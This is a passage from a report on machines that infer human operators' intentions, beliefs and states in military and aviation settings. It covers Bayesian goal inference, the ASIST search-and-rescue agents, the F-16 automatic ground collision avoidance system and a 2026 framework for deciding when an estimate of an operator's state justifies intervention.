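| Probability after two turns | 0.028 / 0.22 = 0.13 | 0.192 / 0.22 = 0.87 |

After one turn, investigation is the more likely goal, at 0.63, and after the second it looks fairly certain, at 0.87. A designer could match the machine's response to these probabilities. For instance, the machine might prepare the contact's details at 0.63 but display them only at 0.87.

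The second step treats the turns as independent, meaning that for a given goal, the first turn doesn't change the probability of the second. This is rarely true of real manoeuvres. For example, a pilot who has started to curve around an obstacle will probably turn again whatever the reason for the first turn. If the second turn only continues the first, it adds no evidence, and the probability of investigation should stay at 0.63.

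The designer also has to set the priors and likelihoods, and can do so by counting what pilots did on earlier flights or by asking experts for estimates, as Honecker did for the demands of helicopter tasks. Old counts will be misleading if a squadron has just received orders to investigate every contact.

### A goal that is not on the list

Now suppose the pilot is turning to avoid a storm, and the contact happens to lie in the same direction. The machine still calculates a probability of 0.87 that the pilot intends to investigate the contact, because its formula includes only two goals, investigating and returning to base, and their probabilities must add up to 1. The machine might then fill the screen with details of the contact when the pilot needs to see the weather.

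If the designer had included avoiding weather with a prior of 0.2, the other priors would shrink proportionally, to 0.56 and 0.24. Suppose a pilot avoiding this storm would also make each turn with probability 0.8. After two turns, the probabilities would be 0.51 for investigating, 0.42 for avoiding weather and 0.07 for returning to base. The pilot's actions are the same, but there is now good reason for the machine to hold back or check the weather radar.

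Designers cannot list every possible goal, so they might add a general category called "something else". Suppose it has a prior of 0.1 and a likelihood of 0.5 for each turn. After two turns, investigation still has a probability of 0.77 because it predicts the turns better than "something else" does. The category is more useful when the pilot does something that no listed goal explains. If the pilot then climbs steeply, with a likelihood of 0.05 under both listed goals and 0.5 under "something else", the probability of "something else" rises from 0.11 to 0.56. Without that category, investigation would stay at 0.87 after the climb, because the climb is equally unlikely under both goals.

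The weakness of this remedy is that the 0.5 is a guess, because nobody knows how likely a pilot with an unknown goal is to climb steeply. That guess determines how readily the machine classifies the pilot's goal as unknown.

### A search-and-rescue platform from 2026

Researchers are still building the tools to collect the data such models need. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026), a project mainly from Lund University in Sweden, presents a simulator in which one person works with a drone and a ground robot to find survivors. The simulator records which camera the operator selects, how the robots move, and when the operator changes speed, route or level of automation.

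The researchers sort the operator's behaviour into six levels, from top to bottom: how the operator interprets the situation, the goals that follow from that interpretation, trade-offs between objectives, general plans, individual actions and physical limits. The trade-off level resembles Schneider's quality goals, since it includes choices such as whether the robot's safety matters more than reaching a survivor quickly.

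In the paper's worked example, the operator finds a survivor on the ground robot's video, approaches slowly while checking for other casualties, and speeds up when the path looks clear. Debris then appears, and the operator backs away and decides to deal with it without the drone to save time. The operator then chooses another route and steers around the debris, putting stability before speed.

The simulator can record the new route and that the operator did not use the drone. The wish to save time is harder to establish, because an operator who distrusted the drone or had forgotten about it might have acted the same way. To learn the likelihoods for Bayes' rule, the researchers will need to find out what operators intended, perhaps by asking them at intervals, as Schneider did.

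Maben and colleagues say they are working towards a Bayesian model that would update the probabilities of different intentions as the operator acts. They don't present a finished model or results from participants. The platform provides a way to test whether a drone can offer help at the right moment.

### Testing inferences about what teammates know

DARPA's ASIST programme produced much more data. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (Elliott and Sandberg, 2021) describes the programme's aim as building AI that can infer its human partners' goals and beliefs, predict what they will need and offer suitable help. The agents were to observe teams of people at first and later advise them.

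Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, tested the agents as observers. The researchers recruited 192 people, with an average age of 22, through Reddit, Discord and a university mailing list. The participants formed 64 teams of three, and each team played two 15-minute missions in a version of the video game Minecraft, searching a damaged building for victims.

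The game forced the players to cooperate. They could act as medics, searchers who moved victims or engineers who cleared rubble. A medic could treat an ordinary victim alone for 10 points, but treating a critical victim earned 50 and required all three players to be present. Hidden plates in some rooms froze anyone who entered until a medic arrived.

The experimenters also gave each player a map showing victims and rubble in a part of the building that the others' maps left out. The players could leave numbered markers for one another, but they did not all have the same key. Marker 1 meant "no victim here" and marker 2 meant "regular victim here" for two players, and the reverse for the third. Nobody told them that their keys might differ, so a player could walk past a victim after misreading a teammate's marker.

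Six research groups built agents to observe the teams. One agent used a neural network, another constructed a story of what each player was doing, and several used some form of Bayesian inference. They had to make four kinds of prediction:

| Prediction | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|
| The team's final score | Measured by the size of the error |
| Which player had which map | 1 in 6 |
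| Which player had the different marker key | 1 in 3 |
| Whether that player would enter a room after seeing a teammate's marker | 1 in 2 |

The last prediction is a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child has to say where Sally will look for an object that somebody moved while she was away. To answer correctly, the child must use Sally's false belief instead of the object's real position. Similarly, the agent has to consider what the marker means to the player who sees it.

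Freeman and colleagues compared the agents with human observers on 24 missions that were not in the agents' training data. The humans did better than every agent on all four measures. Averaged over the measures, their margin over guessing was 0.47, compared with 0.35 for the agents. These averages are only a rough guide, because they combine errors in a score with percentages of correct answers. No agent was consistently better than the others.

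The human observers also watched videos of the players' screens and heard them talk, while the agents mainly used a record of events in the game. A player who said "I thought 2 meant empty" would have revealed the answer to anyone listening. The experiment therefore cannot separate how well people and agents reason from how much information each had about the team.

The agents' predictions of the final score and the marker keys improved as the missions went on. The score may have become easier to predict partly because fewer victims remained to be rescued, which left fewer possible outcomes. Predictions about the maps did not reliably improve. Other researchers in the programme found that players often ignored their maps, and an agent cannot infer knowledge from behaviour if the knowledge does not affect that behaviour.

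### How one agent inferred a false belief

*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard, 2023) explains how ToMCAT, an agent from one of the six groups, worked out which player had the different marker key. ToMCAT starts by treating all three players as equally likely to have it. Every second, it checks whether a victim is visible on each player's screen and whether the player has put down marker 1 or 2. It assumes that a player notices every visible victim and remembers it for about five seconds.

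If a player sees an ordinary victim and immediately puts down marker 2, the action fits the common key, while marker 1 would fit the reversed key. A single marker is weak evidence, because the player might be following a meaning the team has agreed on instead of the key on their own screen. ToMCAT therefore uses Bayes' rule to estimate each player's key and the team's adopted key at the same time. It learns from earlier missions how likely players are to use each marker in each situation.

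In one mission, a player marked a room containing victims with a 2. At first, the agent wrongly became more confident that this player had the reversed key, because it attributed the marker to a team agreement. It corrected its estimate as the player kept using the common key. Meanwhile, another player repeatedly followed the reversed key, and the agent identified that player as the one with the false belief.

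Across 52 missions, the ToMCAT agent chose the right player 65% of the time when tested on missions left out of its training, compared with 33% for guessing. On a separate set of 12 missions that people had also judged, the agent scored 41% and the human observers 33%, no better than guessing. Those scores amount to about five correct answers for the agent and four for the observers, too small a difference to show that the agent was better. The small number of missions also makes it hard to compare the observers' poor score with their lead in the larger evaluation.

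Soares and colleagues also gave the agent a valuable clue by telling it that exactly one player had a different key, whereas a commander's staff might have several misunderstandings or none. The agent did not use the players' conversations, but the researchers expect that doing so would improve its accuracy.

Some of the agent's mistakes came from players who hardly used the markers and so gave it little evidence. Others came from players who put down the wrong marker and quickly replaced it, which the agent counted as two deliberate acts. The assumption that players notice every victim on the screen probably caused some errors too.

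One player used marker 2 for rooms with rubble that needed clearing. ToMCAT allowed only two meanings for that marker, "regular victim" and "no victim". Since the rooms contained rubble but no victims, it treated each marker as evidence for the reversed key. As in the weather problem, the true explanation was not on the list, so evidence for it increased the probability of a wrong one, and more markers of the same kind would have made the agent more confident in that wrong explanation.

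### Whether the advice helped

A correct inference helps a team only if the agent can turn it into useful advice. *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling* (2023) describes an attempt to do this in a simulated rescue. A Bayesian network estimates how a person is making decisions and uses the estimate to choose what advice to give and when.

A later ASIST study tested advice from AI. According to *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), each team had three people and either one AI adviser or none, and the advisers sent messages through the game's chat. *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action* reports that performance improved with messages that stated objective facts or got information to the right person at the right time, but worsened with messages meant only to motivate the team. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents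 in Collaborative Environments* also examines how the advisers' messages affected team performance.

Encouragement may have hurt results because it takes time to read and contains nothing a rescuer can use. Or advisers may have sent it mainly to teams that were already struggling, in which case the messages would accompany poor results without causing them. To tell which explanation is right, experimenters would have to choose at random which struggling teams received encouragement.

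Comparing kinds of message also does not show whether a team is better off with an adviser at all. That requires a comparison with the teams that had no adviser, because the advisers may have helped with some messages and done as much harm with others. Fiore (2025), in *Social Science and Social AI*, likewise summarises findings that such agents help teamwork in some cases and hinder it in others.

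A more basic criticism is that the advisers may not have needed to infer anyone's beliefs. *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that people and agents in the ASIST studies could resolve their interactions, perhaps optimally, without theory of mind. A proper test would need a task too complex to solve without reasoning about what each person knows.

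An adviser with access to all three marker keys could have shown them to everyone at the start, which would have removed the false belief before anyone placed a marker. The Patriot battery needed a similar remedy, since its crew lacked information that other people had. Inferring beliefs would be more useful for the player who marked rubble with a 2, because no key contained that meaning. Even then, an adviser that noticed markers fitting neither key could have asked the player what the markers meant.

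## Automatic ground collision avoidance: acting without reading the pilot's mind

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters can take the controls from the pilot without inferring anything about the pilot's goals, beliefs or consciousness. It calculates whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, pulls up at the last moment that still avoids a crash. It is meant to prevent crashes in which the aircraft works properly but the pilot has blacked out, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on something else. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The company developed the system with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and it entered service in late 2014.

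### From the terrain map to the pull-up

Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a briefing by the NASA manager of the flight tests, describes most of the process:

1. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation supply the aircraft's position and motion.
2. The software scans the map around the aircraft's path, groups the points by distance and keeps the highest in each group. This gives it a simple profile of the terrain.
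3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The prediction includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull of 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb.
4. It compares this path with the terrain profile, allowing a safety margin. While the path stays clear, the pilot flies as usual and the software repeats the calculation.
5. When the path touches the profile, the autopilot takes over and flies the recovery.
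6. Once the aircraft is going to clear the terrain, the autopilot gives control back.

The software has to predict the recovery because an aircraft can still be in the air when it is too late to avoid the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* with the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles an hour. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a, at distance d from the wall, can stop in time only if v² ≤ 2ad. For a diving fighter, the equivalent limit depends on its speed, dive angle and load and on the shape of the terrain, so the software simulates the recovery instead of using a fixed formula.

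Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilot hears a warning and sees chevrons converging on the head-up display before the autopilot takes over. If the pilot responds by pulling up, the aircraft's predicted path rises and the autopilot does not need to take over. The software needs no information about whether the pilot noticed the warning.

### A recovery over Arizona

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) reports that the turn reached up to 8.4 g. The nose dropped, and the student's instructor watched the dive from another aircraft. The timeline below takes the starting altitude and speed from Hobbs and colleagues and the other figures from Jalopnik's *Watch An F-16 Save The Life Of Its Unconscious Pilot*.

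| Time from first radio call | Altitude | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Over 17,000 ft | Over 400 knots | The student loses consciousness in the turn |
| 0 seconds | 12,320 ft | 587 knots | The nose is almost 50° below the horizon and the instructor calls "2 recover!" |
| 2 seconds | 10,800 ft | 613 knots | The dive reaches 55° and the instructor calls again |
| Just under 4 seconds | 8,760 ft | 652 knots | The instructor calls a third time and Auto GCAS begins the recovery |
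| Lowest point | 4,370 ft | Not given | The aircraft stops descending |

When the autopilot took over, the aircraft was falling about 1,000 feet per second and would have hit the ground within about seven seconds. It lost almost 4,400 feet during the recovery. According to Hobbs and colleagues, its lowest point was less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the pull-up and pulled harder than the autopilot, so a fully automatic recovery would have come closer to the ground.

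The unconscious student could not respond to the instructor's calls or the cockpit's spoken warnings. Auto GCAS used the terrain and the state of the aircraft as inputs, so it did not detect that the student was unconscious. Those inputs would have been the same if the student had been awake but staring at the wrong instrument. Auto GCAS also doesn't check whether the pilot is awake before it returns control. If the student had still been unconscious and the aircraft had started another dive, the same calculation should have triggered another recovery.

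### What the system assumes about the pilot

Auto GCAS waits until a pilot who was aware of the danger and able to respond would already have pulled up. Its designers call an activation after that point nuisance-free. To find the point, they used a measure called time available, which is how much longer the recovery could wait before the aircraft scraped the ground. For a steady dive towards flat ground, it is roughly:

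T = (h − r) / v

Here h is the aircraft's height above the ground, r is the height it needs to recover and v is its rate of descent. In an invented example, one aircraft is falling at 800 feet a second and needs 4,000 feet to recover, so at 5,200 feet it has 1.5 seconds left. Another is falling at 200 feet a second and needs only 500 feet, so it has the same 1.5 seconds left at 800 feet. A fixed trigger at 5,200 feet would interrupt the second pilot more than 20 seconds too early, while one at 800 feet would be far too late for the first.

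In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated the timing and their own anxiety. Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers used the results to set the limit at 1.5 seconds, so an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds available. A test pilot who worked on the system gives the same figure in Aviation Today (2018).

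This limit is a very small operator model. It predicts when a capable pilot would act, but doesn't estimate what the actual pilot is thinking or why they haven't acted. The prediction could be wrong for an unusually bold pilot who means to pull up with one second to spare, but even then the autopilot would mostly do what the pilot was about to do.

The software does not need to infer the pilot's intent, for a similar reason. A pilot in a steep turn may be attacking, evading or unconscious, but in all three cases wants to avoid the ground. If the pilot were dodging a missile, Auto GCAS would level the aircraft's wings only when continuing the turn was about to cause a crash.

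Intent still matters when the pilot has a good reason to be near the ground, but the designers handled those cases without inferring it. One requirement rules out automatic recoveries during landings. For low-level flying, the pilot can accept more risk by switching from the normal setting to a "min" setting, which has smaller safety margins and gives less protection.

### Why preventing a crash came third

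The designers of Auto GCAS required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, avoid interfering with the mission and prevent collisions. Under the first requirement, it should manoeuvre only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit, which could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the equipment it relies on and doesn't act if any of it has failed. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

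The second requirement came from experience with earlier systems. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of ground-collision avoidance technology, because pilots soon learned to ignore them. An unnecessary takeover could have a worse effect than an unnecessary warning. One pilot interviewed during development thought a single unnecessary takeover would make many pilots switch the system off.

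By the time of Skoog's briefing, a test F-16 had made more than 2,500 automatic recoveries over 22 years of development, with more than 40 evaluation pilots. For the next flights, crews planned to dive the aircraft at flat ground and at mountains, at angles of up to 90 degrees. They would simulate every run first, begin with at least four seconds available, and work down through three and two seconds to 1.5, stopping sooner if they became uncomfortable. Separate flights, including an operational assessment, would look for unwanted activations, because a system that always pulled up early would pass the collision tests even though it was unsuitable for ordinary flying.

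### Who has the last word

The pilot can switch Auto GCAS off and can stop a recovery at any time, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *Demonstration of how the Auto GCAS works*. A conscious pilot can also add to the recovery. The first pilot the system saved pulled 7 g and levelled out 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the autopilot would have alone. A disoriented pilot who realises something is wrong can start a recovery with a separate control.

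NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, recounts that the early test team always let pilots override the autopilot because the pilots insisted on final authority. Tests weakened the case for this by showing that even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude. A disoriented pilot may be convinced that the wrong direction is right, and the software has no estimate of the pilot's state that would justify rejecting the input. The version in service nevertheless kept the override. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system.

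Some fighter pilots readily accepted the automatic takeover. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, Skoog recalls that they told him, "Take me out of the loop." They reasoned that anyone with only a split second left to avoid a crash clearly no longer understood the situation.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The latest count is Lockheed Martin's figure of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, which JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reported in December 2026. Lockheed Martin's website already gave the same totals alongside fielding plans for 2019 and 2020, so the company may not have updated them for some time.

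The evidence that the system saved a particular pilot can be very strong. An unconscious student in a 55-degree dive had almost no other way to survive. The evidence is weaker when a conscious pilot helps with the recovery, because that pilot might have managed it alone, although an aware pilot should already have started recovering by the time the system acts.

Both organisations count only rescues and do not report how many crashes an active system failed to prevent. The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. Checking that claim would require records of both failures and successes, including whether the system was on and able to act each time. The conditions in which it is designed to stay inactive are known gaps in its protection.

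Lockheed says more than 600 newer F-16s have the system, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says it moved to the F-35 in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will begin fitting it to two types of jet. Israel's F-16s are also due to receive it. In 2018, Boeing and Airbus had no plans to put such a system on airliners.

Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, points out that transports, tankers and bombers climb too poorly to rely on a 5-g pull-up alone, and proposes that the system also calculate turns around the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs for small drones and cargo aircraft that choose among three or more prepared manoeuvres. A common approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, then fly it.

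### Where there is no last moment to calculate

The last-moment principle works for ground collisions because the hazard is clear and the deadline can be calculated. The terrain is stationary, and there is no deception to account for. The pull-up is also brief and reversible, so a false activation usually means a few lost seconds and an unplanned change in altitude, though the consequences could be more serious in combat.

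Hobbs and colleagues present Auto GCAS as an example of run time assurance, in which a simple, well-tested safety program monitors a controller and overrides it when necessary. The controller can be a person or a neural network, because the safety program checks only where the aircraft is heading. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies a related method to an experimental F-16.

Air defence also has a deadline, because an interceptor fired too late cannot stop a missile. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the classification is still uncertain at the deadline, the machine must either fire on what may be a friendly aircraft or let through what may be a missile, and neither can be undone.

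Selecting targets on the ground often has no such deadline. A machine cannot calculate that a competent commander would already have attacked a particular building. Competent commanders may disagree about whether to attack it, as Schneider's drone operators disagreed about their priorities, and the right decision may be never to attack. With decisions such as when to retreat, the enemy also responds, so a machine cannot simulate the result as reliably as it can simulate a pull-up.

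Inaction is also more ambiguous when a commander has to approve a strike. A pilot who flies towards a mountain without pulling up has almost certainly not chosen to hit it, but a commander who hasn't approved a strike may be overloaded or unaware of the request, or may have decided against it. A machine that took over whenever an approval was late would treat refusal as incapacity and remove the commander's power to refuse.

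## A 2026 proposal for deciding when an estimate justifies action

Auto GCAS can act without an estimate of the pilot's condition because the terrain sets a deadline. Most help a machine could offer has no such deadline, so its designer has to decide how good an estimate must be before the machine acts on it. In November 2026 Vogl, the US Army researcher who questioned the specificity of physiological signals, published a design for deciding this. It places six layers of processing between the sensors and the machine's response, and sets conditions that evidence must meet to pass from one layer to the next. Vogl presents it as a conceptual framework, with no new sensor or algorithm and no experimental results.

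### From signal to intervention

Suppose a monitor indicates that a pilot's heart rate has risen, and the machine responds by taking over the radio. This makes sense only if the sensor measured the heart rate correctly, the rise means that the pilot is overloaded, the overload is about to cause an error, and taking over the radio will prevent that error.

Vogl's central argument is that evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. A valid signal does not prove which mental state the operator is in, because several states can produce the same signal. Being in that state does not prove that a hazard is coming, because a strained pilot may cope by working harder. A predicted hazard does not prove that intervening will help, because the forecast describes what will probably happen if conditions continue, and an intervention changes those conditions.

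An invented example shows why the last step needs its own evidence. On each of 1,000 approaches to an airport, a perfectly calibrated monitor forecasts a 20% risk that the pilot will drift off course. Without help, 200 pilots drift. The machine's aid keeps half of them on course, but it also confuses 15% of the other 800 pilots and causes them to drift, so the total rises to 220. If the forecast risk were 40%, the same aid would cut the total from 400 to 290. The aid does more good than harm when the risk is above about 23%, but a designer can calculate that threshold only by measuring how often the aid helps pilots and how often it confuses them.

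*Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) finds that systems that act on a live estimate of vigilance remain largely absent from air traffic control. It concludes that such systems need a model of how each response affects safety, as well as a reliable classifier.

### Six layers

Each of the first five layers ends in a gate, a set of criteria that designers write for a particular application. During operation, the gate checks whether the current evidence falls within the conditions that earlier tests covered, but it cannot verify that those tests were sound.

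The first layer is **sensing**. Its gate checks whether the available measurements cover everything the intended forecast needs, at a suitable rate and for long enough. The eye tracker in Jei and colleagues' command centre faced only one of four displays, so it would not be enough to estimate everything the commander knew. The system may continue without a missing measurement only if its designers have validated the remaining set. Otherwise it must collect more data or withhold the inference.

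The **signal quality** gate then checks whether the measurements are reliable, since movement, changing light and badly synchronised clocks can corrupt them. Software can repair some of the damage, but Vogl argues that a repaired signal should not automatically count as much as a clean one. The system can give poor data less weight, restrict its use, look for confirmation or discard it. If the remaining data cannot support the forecast, the system withholds it or switches to a validated fallback. Data that passes the gate carries a record of its defects.

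The gate at the third layer, **individual baseline and context**, checks whether the system has a suitable reference for this operator doing this task. Van Weelden and colleagues' flight trainer might have failed here, because its classifier was trained on different people doing a different task. After a failure, the system may still be allowed to forecast errors directly but not to name a mental state, or the reverse. If the context supports neither, the system withholds the evidence or uses a fallback.

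The next gate, **state inference**, checks whether the system can distinguish the proposed states from one another and whether the distinction matters for the task. High accuracy in a laboratory is not enough to pass. When several explanations remain plausible, the system keeps them all open or withholds the label.

The fifth layer, **risk forecasting**, predicts whether a defined event will happen within a set time, such as a late response to an alert in the next 30 seconds. Its gate checks that the forecast is accurate, calibrated and early enough to be useful. In a calibrated system, the event follows about 20% of the forecasts that give it a 20% chance. If the forecast fails these checks, the system withholds it or uses a fallback.

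The last layer, **adaptation policy**, determines whether the machine may act. Designers set the limits of its authority in advance, so they might let it rearrange a display but not move the flight controls. Higher confidence in an estimate does not widen those limits. The policy compares each permitted action with doing nothing, based on how much the action would interrupt the operator and how easily the operator could reverse it. It also specifies how long help lasts and how the operator can override it, so that the machine does not respond to every small change in the forecast. If no permitted action has enough evidence behind it, the machine waits, looks for more evidence, uses a fallback or leaves the operator alone.

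### Forecasting without naming a mental state

Psychologists call workload and fatigue constructs because nobody can observe them directly. Vogl's "construct-light" approach skips the fourth layer and predicts an operational event from measurements in context.

This route needs its own validation, and a forecast that a pilot will respond late does not show whether the pilot is overloaded, tired or relying too much on the autopilot. Vogl therefore keeps both routes and leaves experiments to determine which works better in each application.

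### Choosing not to act and being unable to tell

Vogl treats leaving the operator alone as a legitimate decision when the evidence supports it. A reliable forecast of low risk is a good reason not to intervene, and so is a reliable forecast of high risk if every available aid would probably make matters worse.

Having no reliable forecast is different, although in both cases the pilot may see the system do nothing. Vogl calls this a loss of assurance and requires designers to decide beforehand how the system will respond. It might seek other evidence, restrict the help it offers or notify someone that its monitoring is impaired. Without such a plan, a monitor could treat the signal from a loose electrode as evidence that the pilot is calm.

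Notifying the pilot also has a drawback, since the message could arrive when the pilot is busiest. Woodruff, Thatcher and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation*, suggest that a monitor should alert others, such as air traffic controllers, to changes in the pilot's condition. The same channel could report that the monitor has stopped working, which would be useful when a pilot is flying alone.

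### An instrument approach, gate by gate

Vogl illustrates the design with a hypothetical simulator flight. A pilot is flying an approach by hand and answering the radio. The pilot is also preparing to check that the flight director, which shows how to steer, has captured the localizer, a radio beam marking the runway's centreline. The system forecasts whether the aircraft will stray too far sideways during the 30 seconds around capture. Vogl assumes that designers have already validated the measurements, the forecast and the permitted responses.

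| Layer | About one minute before capture | As capture approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | EEG, eye, heart, control, flight-path, radio and automation data meet the requirements | The data still meet them |
| Signal quality | Head movement corrupts the EEG, so the system drops the affected data and uses a validated smaller set | The EEG recovers |
| Baseline and context | Physiological activity is moderately raised, as expected on an approach, and the flying is normal | Gaze narrows, radio replies slow, tracking error grows and control inputs become more variable |
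| State inference | The system cannot tell productive engagement from extra effort to keep up, so it gives no label | It cannot separate fatigue, high workload and extra effort, so it again gives no label |
| Risk forecasting | The construct-light forecast is low | The forecast exceeds the limit |
| Adaptation policy | The machine changes nothing | The machine postpones a minor reminder until after capture |

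The reminder is about the status of the electronic flight bag, a tablet-like device that holds charts and documents. Postponing the reminder removes a distraction without changing the flight guidance or hiding a critical alert. The machine is not allowed to take the controls, because the forecast does not show that a takeover would help and the designers have not authorised one.

After capture, the aircraft steadies and the forecast falls. The machine waits until the policy's conditions for recovery are met, then displays the reminder. Vogl cautions against concluding that the postponement worked, since the pilot may have recovered unaided or the task may have become easier. If no smaller set of measurements had been validated, the corrupted EEG could have prevented any forecast, and the system would have had to use its loss-of-assurance response.

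The example makes the logic clear, but it is weak evidence that such a complex system is needed. A fixed rule could postpone every minor reminder during capture without any sensors on the pilot. The delay does almost no harm, so there is little reason to work out which pilots need it. The warning signs that Vogl describes also come from the pilot's gaze, radio replies and flying. An experiment would have to show whether heart and brain measurements improved the forecast.

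### The Air Force's three steps

The US Air Force Research Laboratory had a simpler scheme called Sense-Assess-Augment. Stone, Blackhurst and colleagues (2014), in *Development of the Quantified Human*, credit it to a 2013 report by Galster and Johnson, although three of the chapter's four authors had already described it in *The quantified warrior*, a 2012 article in Armed Forces Journal. In that article, they complained that a modern fighter took more than 1,500 measurements of itself every second but none of its pilot.

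In the Sense step, instruments measure the operator's body and surroundings. The Assess step combines the measurements and interprets them against the person's own baseline and the needs of the task. The Augment step then improves performance, for instance by moving work to the machine or simplifying a display. It can also change the operator through drugs, diet or brain stimulation, which Vogl's proposal does not cover.

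Armed Forces Journal calls Assess the hardest step. One difficulty is that the measurements cover different periods, such as a night's sleep and a minute's heartbeats. Stone and colleagues add that this step also includes choosing the aid, deciding when to give it and checking whether it worked. They compare the danger of treating a signal to prescribing statins, which improve nearly every patient's cholesterol reading but, by an estimate they quote, benefit only one in 100 at-risk patients without previous heart disease. An aid could likewise lower a pilot's heart rate without improving the pilot's flying.

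Researchers then tested parts of the scheme separately. *Real-Time Workload Assessment as a Foundation for Human Performance Augmentation* (Durkee, Geyer and colleagues, 2013) covers Sense and Assess. Ten people did simulated flying tasks at 15 levels of difficulty while sensors recorded their brain, heart and eye activity. Software combined these recordings with information about the person, the task and their performance to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100.

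The software distinguished low from high workload with 83% accuracy over whole five-minute trials and 76% over five-second periods. Its average error on the full scale was 35%, and the error exceeded 50% for some participants. The five-second figure is hard to interpret because participants rated their workload only once per trial, and an algorithm turned each rating into the changing values that the software learned to match.

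The study provides less evidence on whether high workload predicts mistakes, which Durkee and colleagues examined only informally. Their account is also inconsistent. The text describes falls in performance that came before jumps in workload, while the caption to their example describes a jump that came before a fall. A machine could use workload to prevent mistakes only if the jump came first, because otherwise its warning would arrive too late.

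In *Augmenting human performance in remotely piloted aircraft* (2018), Gruenwald, Middendorf and colleagues tested Augment by itself. Twelve people flew simulated drones with and without assistance. Assistance raised their scores by 18% in a surveillance task and 6% in a tracking task, and lowered their workload. The benefit was greater when workload was high, so the researchers recommend giving help only when it is needed, especially if it uses extra resources. Vogl's last layer requires this kind of evidence, but the experiment did not test help triggered by a physiological estimate, so it cannot show what happens when the estimate is wrong.

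Vogl's proposal shares much with Sense-Assess-Augment, including individual baselines, attention to context and the need to check that an aid works. Its main addition is to divide the Assess step into parts that can fail separately and to specify what the machine does after each failure. It also lets the machine make a forecast without estimating the operator's mental state, and it treats the machine's authority as separate from the accuracy of its estimates. In Boyd's terms, Sense-Assess-Augment combines orientation and the decision to help in Assess, while Vogl gives that decision its own layer.

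The difference matters most when software learns how to respond. Durkee, Pappada and colleagues (2014), in *Integrating Cognitive States with Intelligent Systems for Optimal Human-Machine Teaming*, planned to use machine learning to develop the policy for giving help. Under Vogl's rules, a learned policy could choose only among actions that designers had already authorised and tested.

### When strict gates withhold help

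Nobody has tried Vogl's proposal in operation, and it contains no numerical thresholds. Designers must set these for each application, because wrongly delaying a reminder does far less harm than wrongly transferring flight control. This is reasonable, but two designers could follow the same architecture and build very different machines, one that rarely helps and another that constantly interferes.

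Several strict gates in a row can block a lot of useful help. The construct-light route has four gates before the policy layer. Suppose each gate lets the evidence through 95% of the time when an operator needs help. If the gates fail independently, the evidence gets through all four only 81% of the time, so the operator gets no help in almost one case in five.

Real failures would probably happen together. A violent manoeuvre can shake the electrodes loose, make the pilot's baseline irrelevant and put the aircraft outside the conditions that designers tested. The gates would then close at the same time, blocking fewer cases overall than if failures were independent, but concentrating them in emergencies. A good fallback, such as an ordinary alarm that depends only on the flight path, could limit the harm.

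Woodruff and colleagues at the avionics company Collins Aerospace propose linking detection to response more directly. They classify a pilot as normal, impaired or incapacitated, and treat a decline in the pilot's condition much as engineers treat a component failure. A tired pilot would first get a checklist of remedies. If the pilot recovered, a second checklist would cover what they had missed, and the machine would then return their tasks. If the pilot did not recover, the aircraft could increase its automation for an emergency response.

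Hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, shows why early physiological warnings can help. In an experiment cited by Woodruff and colleagues, pilots' blood oxygen fell and heart rate rose within two to three minutes, but they reported no symptoms until about eight minutes. A system that waited for bad flying or a complaint could respond five minutes later than one that monitored these signs. Vogl's gates need not cause that delay, because a blood-oxygen sensor is fairly specific to hypoxia and researchers can safely test the warning on the ground.

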